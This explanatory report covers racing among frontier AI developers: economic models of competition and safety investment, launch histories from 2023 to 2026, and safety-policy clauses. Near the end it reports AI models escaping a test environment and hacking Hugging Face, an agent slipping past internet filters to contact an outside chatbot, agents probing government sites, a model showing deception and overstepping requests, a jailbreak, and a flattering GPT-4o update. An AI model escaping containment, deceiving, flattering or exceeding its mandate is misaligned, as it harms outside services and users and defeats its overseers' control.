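Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effects of competition and externalities separately. In the model, three developers move from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all three have at stake. Each developer considers its own possible loss but ignores the danger it adds for the other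 two.

When developers compete for the prize and ignore part of the danger to one another, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. That chance falls to 12% if arriving early no longer helps a developer win the prize, and to 33% if developers still compete but take full account of the danger to one another. Under a common rule that removes both problems, the transition takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. Competition therefore explains 91% of the difference in risk if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if he removes the externality first. The two problems reinforce each other because a developer that ignores part of the danger finds every gain from speed more attractive.

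These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, and chose the strength of competition so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model also counts only the harm that developers do to one another, and adding the public's losses would make the externality much larger. Because the model leaves out revenue from customers, it cannot show whether buyers' demands would slow the race.

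### Whether first movers keep their lead

A late entrant can learn from the leader and wait for regulation to become clearer, and some researchers argue that the advantages of arriving late often outweigh those of arriving first. Askell and colleagues therefore describe their paper as analyzing more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect such an advantage in AI. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A developer with a better model can use it to program the next one. An AI agent that has learned a customer's preferences and habits is also hard to replace. But Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting that user data may matter less when rivals can get similar data or when a model soon stops learning much from it.

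The business market offers some evidence against a lasting advantage. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic had a public product, but by mid-2025 Anthropic was earning more from businesses that build on its models. Some customers use models from several developers at once, which makes switching easier. This evidence doesn't settle what would happen with AGI. RAND, a research organisation, contrasts the view that rivals would eventually catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, with the view that AGI might let a leader stay ahead permanently.

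However, the competition argument holds even without permanent dominance, as long as a developer loses more from a delay than it saves by waiting. If customers leave during a month's delay, the developer loses about a month of their business when they can easily come back, but much more when they are tied to the rival for years. Easy switching therefore weakens the argument considerably but doesn't defeat it. In Gan's model, halving the effect of an early arrival on the chance of winning cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, still far above the 6% under a common rule.

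Launch decisions also depend on what developers believe. A company that wrongly expects the first mover to keep most of the market will hurry just as much as one that is right. Askell and colleagues note that a leader far ahead of its nearest rival has less reason to trade safety for speed. But that leader's customers might have no comparable product to switch to, so their threats to leave would carry less weight.

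### Whether developers care about more than profit

All these calculations assume that developers want only money or survival. Askell and colleagues regard this as a worst case and don't find it plausible, because these companies have leaders, investors and staff who care about the effects of their products. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

Such concern would make a developer act as if it bore more of the harm. Suppose the developer in the delay example would have to pay for 20% of the harm, and its managers cared half as much about the other 80% as about their own losses. They would act as if they bore 60% of it, which is just enough to make them wait.

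People at these companies have said publicly that they want to slow down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios story. The signatories asked the US government to support an international framework for limiting the speed of AI development, and acknowledged that no company could bear the consequences of slowing down alone. In September 2026 the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace and said they would put safety over growth even if that required sacrifices, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

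These statements are better evidence of what developers would like than of what they would do alone. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time, but the companies' proposals depend on cooperation. OpenAI did say it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, which may have been a real sacrifice. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times argues in *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) that the companies wanted to protect their market dominance, and notes that they were still expanding their computing power and releasing new models. The newspaper has its own interest in discrediting American companies. Still, Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a firm may support common rules out of self-interest, because they relieve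 it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

It is also unclear how much one conscientious developer could achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond only partly, and how they respond depends on the size of the prize, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all developers. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, and Gan concludes that it would not change the pace of the race.

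Concern for the public doesn't always favour waiting, either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* assumes that AI company leaders believe whoever wins the race to AGI will decide humanity's fate. A leader who believes this and considers rivals less careful may hurry to be first, even at the expense of profit.

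## The view that buyers improve products without slowing the race

In the third view, business buyers get the dependable products they ask for, and the race continues at least as fast as before. Developers fix the failures their customers notice, because those failures cost them sales, but they have much less reason to fix failures that hurt only outsiders. Since a developer can sell a more dependable agent for more kinds of work, developers also race to improve reliability.

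### How reliability can speed up adoption

The earlier formula for what a business should pay implies that even a free agent is worth using only if a failure costs less than V × r/(1 − r), where V is the value of a completed task and r is the agent's success rate. If V is $100, this limit is $1,900 for an agent that is 95% reliable, $9,900 at 99%, and $99,900 at 99.9%. A developer that cuts errors can therefore sell its agent for work that was previously too risky to hand over.

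A reader's comment on *The case for AGI safety products*, an essay by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that some work on alignment, which means making AI systems follow human intentions, can pay for itself. According to the comment, this work makes systems more reliable and easier to observe and control, which raises the value of deploying them. The comment calls this a "negative alignment tax", the "tax" being what alignment work costs a developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, similarly presents safety research as a way to help people "embrace AI with confidence". It adds that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts.

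A developer can serve more customers without testing any less, so faster adoption is not in itself racing. But it raises the cost of waiting. In the earlier example of a month's delay, if a more dependable product doubled the $15 million at stake, the developer would no longer wait, even if it had to pay for all of the harm. Greater reliability might also reduce the harm, in which case an early launch would matter less.

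The effect of safety work on capability research depends partly on where a developer finds the resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, customers and internal use. The paper's reference case gives 50% to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A developer that doubled the safety share could take the extra 5% from capability research, which would then fall by a tenth. It could also leave capability research untouched and take the 5% from customers, who would get less service for a while. Work on ordinary reliability involves the same choice. Buyers may get a better product either way, but only taking computing power from capability research directly slows that research.

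### One provider and many customers

Tsoy works out how much safety the market produces when one provider sells an AI model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that add a chatbot to their customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose customers or pay a fine. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can profit from making the chatbot safer because agencies will pay more for it.

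The provider and the firms act in this order, each looking ahead to what the others will do:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until everything sells.

Each firm negotiates with the provider separately and takes the other firms' deals as given. If talks fail, the firm goes without AI. Otherwise, the two sides share the gain from the deal according to their bargaining power. If access to the AI model is worth $1 million to an agency after its safety costs and the provider's running costs, and the two sides have equal power, a subscription brings the provider $500,000 on top of those running costs. The provider earns less if it charges by the amount of text processed, because this fee makes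 each extra sale more expensive for the firm. The provider then also invests less in safety.

A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b/(n_eff)^β

Here n_eff is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's product, a is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained AI model, b is the extra cost when n_eff is 1, and β describes how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. If a = 0.2, b = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the cost is 0.6 when n_eff is 1, 0.3 when it is 16 and 0.24 when it is 100. The first 15 added units of data reduce the cost by 0.30, but the next 84 reduce it by only 0.06. These values illustrate the shape of the curve, though Tsoy's main results assume a smaller b.

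Data the provider collects is less useful to a firm than data from the firm's own work. If the provider collects n examples, they count as n^ρ of the firm's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the provider needs 256 examples to match 16 of the firm's own, but the provider's examples help every firm at once.

Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer firm has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. The firm gains from this business, but much of it is only a transfer within the industry. If β is 0.5 and the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each of two firms wants about 21% more effective data than would be best for the industry, and each of 20 firms wants nearly four times as much. But more competition also leaves each firm with less profit to protect, so each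 firm's safety target falls as the number of firms grows, though it stays above the level that would be best for the industry.

The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the gain from its work. Suppose 20 agencies each want an n_eff of 16, data costs the same for everyone, ρ is 0.5, and the provider receives half of each agency's gain through a subscription. Once the provider has collected n examples, one more saves the agencies about 10/√n examples in total. Collecting more is worthwhile for the industry until n reaches 100, but the provider stops at 25 because it receives only half the saving.

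Each agency then has to add 11 examples instead of 6, and the industry collects about 245 in total when 220 would have been enough. The chatbots are equally safe in both cases, because the agencies make up the difference. They would all gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone. If there are enough agencies, the provider may do so much that they add nothing, in which case its choice determines how safe the products are.

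Minimum standards never lower safety in this model. Requiring every chatbot to have an n_eff of at least 10 changes nothing, because the agencies already want 16. If the rule requires 25, they add more data. If a rule requires the provider to collect 100 examples, the agencies add less data and the chatbots stay at 16, but the industry saves money. Overly strict rules could make firms give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market.

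In an appendix, Tsoy considers a market with several providers. A firm that can turn to a rival negotiates a lower fee, but safety investments stay the same because the rival's offer doesn't change how much an extra example is worth. This assumes that switching is costly enough to stop the providers from competing away all their profits. A firm that uses a freely downloadable AI model generally ends up with less safety data, since no provider does the work for it.

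Making the provider liable for accidents may not help either. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and safety stays the same. Additional liability increases safety investment if more training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, it mainly lowers profits and may reduce investment.

Tsoy's results support the third view's claim that buyers improve products, since the provider improves its product without any legal duty to do so. They can't show whether buyers slow the race, because the provider in the model chooses how much safety data to collect but not when to launch. The model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more data. Harm to third parties affects safety investment only if it costs a firm or the provider money, for example through a fine.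 Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the others, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a minimum safety standard can make products less safe. In its model, one provider and one customer firm share the revenue from a product. The provider first sets the product's level of safety, and the firm may then raise it. In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

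With an even split and no regulation, each side adds 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator forbids the firm to sell anything below 0.49, the provider can stop working on safety altogether, because the firm must supply the whole 0.49 to sell the product. The provider's profit rises to 0.245 and the firm's falls to about 0.005, which is still more than it would earn by not selling. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than without the rule.

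A lower standard can do more damage. If the regulator requires 0.40, the provider again stops there and the product ends up at 0.40. If the standard is below 0.375, stopping there would lose the provider more revenue than it saved, so it acts as it would without the standard. Standards for both the provider and the firm can work much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the firm must raise the product to 1, each earns 0.25 and safety is twice what it was without regulation. Neither would do this voluntarily, because each would rather save money on its own share.

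The two models differ mainly in what happens when a provider neglects safety. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated firm adds 0.25 to safety whatever the provider has done. A provider that does less therefore gets a worse product and less revenue, unless a minimum standard forces the firm to fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, firms aim for a certain total level of safety and fill the gap even without a standard, so a weak standard gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. They also negotiate their fees after the provider has invested, and pay less if it has left them more to do.

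Tsoy says the disagreement comes from these cost assumptions and from the lack of explicit competition and bargaining in the other model. The cost assumptions probably matter more than bargaining alone, because Laufer and colleagues still find the effect when the two sides negotiate their shares before investing. They leave competition between several firms to future work.

Which model is more realistic may depend on the fault. A travel agency can probably correct a chatbot's answers about its own cancellation terms. It is much less able to correct dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, and may never discover such behaviour.

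### Catastrophes and ordinary failures

*On closed-door AI safety research* describes safety and reliability as "important unique selling points" for corporate customers. However, a customer has no special reason to care whether its own supplier might cause a catastrophe. If buying from a riskier developer raises the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a billion, the expected harm is $10,000, but a customer that would suffer a millionth of the damage should pay only one cent to avoid it. Customers who care about the world might still pay more, much as some people prefer companies that give to climate charities.

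Even those customers should care about more than their own supplier's safety. A developer that publishes its safety research can make its rivals' models safer too, but it gives up an advantage it could have sold. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that developers may withhold research for this reason. If a discovery would help prevent both ordinary errors and catastrophes, competition over reliability could lead a developer to withhold it, leaving other developers' models more dangerous than necessary.

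But the two kinds of failure sometimes overlap. An agent that secretly uses a customer's computers for unauthorised tasks wastes the customer's money. In a more capable system, the same behaviour could be an early sign that people are losing control of it. A developer that learns to prevent this behaviour satisfies the customer and may also make loss of control less likely.

*The case for AGI safety products* identifies two ways in which work on ordinary failures could help prevent catastrophes. First, it may produce a method that researchers lack, such as a good way of monitoring agents or of understanding what happens inside a model, which they can then apply to many kinds of failure. Second, the same safeguard can work against several threats. For example, access limits that protect a company from a dishonest employee can also protect it from a misaligned AI system. Because ordinary failures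 are common, researchers can also test their ideas on them much more quickly.

The essay makes this argument only for some areas of safety research, and excludes most theory and governance work because customers are unlikely to pay for it. The argument also depends on whether lessons from today's systems apply to much more capable ones. Even if they do, commercial pressure may pull a safety company "sideways". It might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that they pay more for capability tests or training environments. Apollo Research was becoming a for-profit company that sells monitoring tools, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, though the essay discusses the risk of motivated reasoning.

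Customers may not even demand protection from every ordinary failure. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that the commercial race favours an engaging experience over wider social effects, and that alignment research has overlooked side-effects such as sycophancy. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear, which they may enjoy even when it misleads them. Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities (about one in eight) as safety and reliability research. Paper counts are only a rough guide to companies' priorities, because companies increasingly keep their research private.

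*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for preventing AI systems from taking over could make catastrophic misuse more likely, because they give people finer control over what the systems do. Businesses want agents that carry out instructions exactly, but such agents would also be more useful to terrorists. The paper therefore recommends looking for safety methods that don't provide such detailed control, but these may be harder to sell.

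Safety work that attracts customers may also advance capability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) treats this as a problem for anyone trying to slow the race by funding alignment research, because alignment and capability work cannot be cleanly separated. It proposes funding only projects whose results correlate weakly enough with general capability. Buyers have no reason to apply such a test and would usually prefer research that improves both safety and capability.

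### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a well-known example of research that made AI both better behaved and easier to sell. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kinds of answers those people prefer. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards aligning more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

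Christiano defends RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), though he warns that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment. He argues that safety research generally contributes little to capabilities, because relatively few people do it and they aren't trying to advance capabilities. He also thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially, since developers could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good examples.

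A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. A defender of the research answered that the underlying model had also become much stronger, and another commenter gave most of the credit to ChatGPT's free, convenient chat interface.

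They also disagreed about how much difference the money made. If total AI investment was $200–500 billion in 2023, an extra $10 billion would increase it by 2–5%. The defender guessed that an increase of this size in a single year would bring AGI forward by less than a week, and that without the ChatGPT release AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought the extra money would have a larger effect than most AI investment because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

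These were rough guesses from early 2023 about when AGI will arrive, not about whether Google or Microsoft cut their testing to compete. It is also hard to separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. But even the defender estimated only a small acceleration from ChatGPT, and Christiano argued that developers would soon have found other ways to make chatbots useful, which implies that holding back RLHF would not have delayed them for long.

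## Whether AI launches slowed between 2023 and 2026

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fear of bad publicity made some of the largest technology companies reluctant to release their most advanced AI. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, published a few months after ChatGPT's launch, attributes this reluctance to failures like Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 that users soon got to repeat racist statements. Many observers believed that Google and Meta had systems at least as good as ChatGPT but kept them private for fear of offence or liability. Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific research, in November 2022 but took it down after three days because scholars complained that it produced unreliable information.

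Anthropic also delayed a release. It finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, but Dario Amodei held it back for more internal safety tests. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and the race Amodei had wanted to avoid setting off began anyway. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the delay probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

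AI companies showed some restraint before the race began, but business buyers had little to do with it. Google and Meta were worried about their reputations, while Anthropic was worried about the technology itself. OpenAI was smaller than Google or Meta and, as Axios points out, had less money and reputation at risk. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the large companies also had to worry about falling behind, and Google reportedly declared a "code red" to ship AI products more aggressively.

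### Bing and Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft announced a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google.

Both products failed in public within days. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Testing had revealed part of the problem before the launch, when some trial users complained on a Microsoft forum about the chatbot's hostile behaviour.

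Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, because long conversations seemed to confuse the model. It began relaxing the limits four days later. This restraint was modest, since the company kept the product running.

Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, six weeks after the mistake in the advertisement. In April, The New York Times reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The director in charge of the review changed their assessment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. The Times also reported that a Microsoft executive had told colleagues it would be a fatal error to worry about things they could fix later.

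Alphabet's shares may have fallen because investors thought its product was unreliable, or equally because they feared that Google was losing to Microsoft. In the second case, Google's natural response was to hurry.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

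Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned that same week and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The Post's account is the best evidence from this period that a launch date determined the length of a test. The timing suggests that Google's conference determined the launch date, but this is less certain because OpenAI never gave it as the reason.

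OpenAI released GPT-4o's text model on schedule and delayed only the new voice mode. It had planned to give voice mode to a small group of subscribers in late June, but postponed this by a month to improve the model's ability to refuse certain content, polish the user experience and prepare enough computing capacity.

### The spring of 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023. Some had less than a week with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. People who had done the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It released o3 on 16 April.

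Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for significant new models. Google said it had tested the model but that the release was experimental, and it published a short card on 16 April. Critics called the card meagre, and 60 British members of parliament signed a letter in August accusing the company of breaking its commitments. The delay doesn't prove that Google tested too little, but business buyers had access to the model for three weeks before they could read even a brief account of its safety tests.

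On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering it praised plainly bad ideas. The failure was obvious to users, who complained and posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. No rival's launch clearly prompted the update.

In its account of the mistake, published in early May, OpenAI said that the update had done well in automated tests and that a trial with a small share of users suggested they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway. It later promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when test results are good. Early user feedback had therefore supported launching the flattering version, and users put pressure on OpenAI only after the wider public noticed the problem. Their complaints led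 OpenAI to withdraw the update very quickly but came too late to delay its launch.

### Whether anyone has measured a slowdown

No sound data series exists for either release intervals or testing times. Release intervals depend on what counts as a release. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, almost 29 months apart. But it also released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 in between, and if those count, the average gap was just under five months. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5 after about 13 months. OpenAI therefore appears to have sped up dramatically if only whole-number versions count, but including every release means deciding how to treat each small update.

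OpenAI writes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on catastrophic risks, that it can develop and deploy better models "more often than ever". It credits advances in reasoning, which can add new abilities with less training than before. These advances would explain more frequent launches even if developers were not racing.

Testing times are even harder to compare because the figures measure different things. The six months for GPT-4 covered a long programme of evaluation, the single week for GPT-4o covered one set of tests, and the few days for o3 were how long some testers had access to the model. People who disliked the shorter testing times were also more likely to talk to journalists about them.

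Even an accurate count of testing days would not show how much testing was done. Twenty people working 40 hours a week do 3,200 hours of testing in four weeks, and 80 people do the same amount in one. Automated tests can do even more. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent launches, and adds occasional "deep dives" by human experts. But some faults take time to find, however many people are looking. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

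The reports therefore support only the conclusion that several developers launched with less testing than some of their own staff wanted, and that testers at OpenAI had less time than before. They aren't enough to estimate how often developers cut testing short in this way.

### Products that companies held back

The best-known delay of the period was at Apple, which sells AI to many people but is not a frontier developer. In June 2024 it announced a version of Siri that would draw on users' personal information and act inside their apps, and it advertised the feature with its new phones. In March 2025 it said the work was taking longer than expected and postponed the release to "the coming year".

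Apple's executives gave a fuller reason that June, telling The Wall Street Journal that the company had a working version but that its error rate was too high and releasing it would have disappointed customers more than the delay did. Bloomberg had reported that the features worked properly only about two-thirds to 80% of the time. This is the closest case on record to the first view, since a company refused to ship an agent because it was unreliable. Yet Apple had announced and advertised the product before it worked, which looks like a response to competition, and some customers sued over the advertisements. Apple also mainly sells phones, so the delay hurt it much less than it would hurt a developer whose whole income comes from AI models.

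Microsoft postponed Recall, a feature that regularly takes pictures of a user's screen so that an AI system can search them later. The company had planned to launch it on new computers in June 2024, but before the launch outside security researchers showed publicly how easily an intruder could read the stored pictures. This gave buyers information they could hardly have found for themselves. Microsoft redesigned the feature and released it generally in April 2025.

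OpenAI twice postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the first delay was because researchers had found something worth adding. He said the second was for more safety tests, since the company could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released the model in August. The reason for the second delay suggests that companies launch hosted products sooner partly because they can fix or withdraw them, as OpenAI did with the flattering update.

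### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies also address competition. These policies typically name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability, such as one that helps novices make known biological weapons, needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

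Under a clause that OpenAI added in April 2025, the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

- Lower safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to show this.

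The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little when a terrorist can use an unprotected model instead. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI stood at 8 when a rival released a comparable model at 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4 if the extra risk were small enough, and other developers with the same clause could do likewise. None would fall below the rival, which limits the race to the bottom, but the least careful company could end up setting the level for everybody.

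Critics had further complaints about the 2025 version. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall that the company had updated the document but wrote that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe noted that OpenAI no longer treated persuasion as a core risk.

These policies barely address ordinary reliability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An agent that deletes one company's database falls far below that threshold, so the clause neither protects business buyers nor allows OpenAI to give them a worse product. Any protection would have to come from pressure by the buyers themselves.

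Other companies had similar provisions. A note in Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google's 2025 framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would reduce the risk to society only if all the relevant developers adopted them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its well-known pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough protections. Amodei had hoped that rivals would copy the pledge. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the revised policy, under which Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

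Anthropic's new promise to wait applies mainly when a delay is least likely to let a rival overtake it. If a rival is three months behind, for example, Anthropic could spend a month on extra tests and still be first. The policy no longer commits it to wait when the rival is only two weeks behind, even if the model is just as dangerous. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

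There is a serious case for the revision, since a developer that stops alone may achieve little and lose its influence. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published the same month as the revision, quotes Amodei as saying that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". But Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, told Axios that the companies had resisted regulation for years and so had themselves to blame for the race. In 2024, Perrigo had already quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warning that voluntary commitments of this kind could easily give way to the profit motive.

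Nobody has shown that Anthropic's customers asked for the change or objected to it. Axios mentions that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Consumers may well reward a company for taking a stand, but this one concerned military use of Claude and had nothing to do with delaying a launch.

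### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government caused the most abrupt interruption of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

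Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials gave no details in writing, but that it understood they were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which might help users find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying such a standard to everyone would halt nearly all new launches. It also said that government bodies, private groups and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch.

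The government was worried about what hostile users could do with a model that worked well, so its concern was not a demand for reliability. Customers were pushing against the safeguards. Anthropic says that many users complained that the safeguards were too broad, and that its decision to keep customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks hurt its dealings with them. A safeguard against misuse can make a product less useful to honest buyers, whose demand for a dependable tool then gives the developer a reason to weaken the safeguard.

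### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August OpenAI decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical cyberattack abilities.

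On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest run the company had planned stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this OpenAI's first pause in any AI development for safety reasons. Most earlier delays had affected only products, but this one slowed the research behind them.

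OpenAI reported that the pause delayed its frontier research, and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Work on customers' products continued throughout the pause.

OpenAI also told Axios that it was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out the Critical level (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It confirmed in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Ten days later, Astra was already on sale and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan for lack of computing power (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). At most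 five weeks therefore passed between the first alarm about Astra and its launch. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

OpenAI soon paused training again. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and used it to contact an outside chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and the company decided never to restart that training run. ChatGPT and the service that businesses build on were unaffected.

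OpenAI's pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

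While training was still paused, OpenAI also said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. It had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking back. Beaumont calls this a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI had scrapped an October launch. In either case, customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a new version, because by 17 November the research organisation Epoch AI was comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's latest model.

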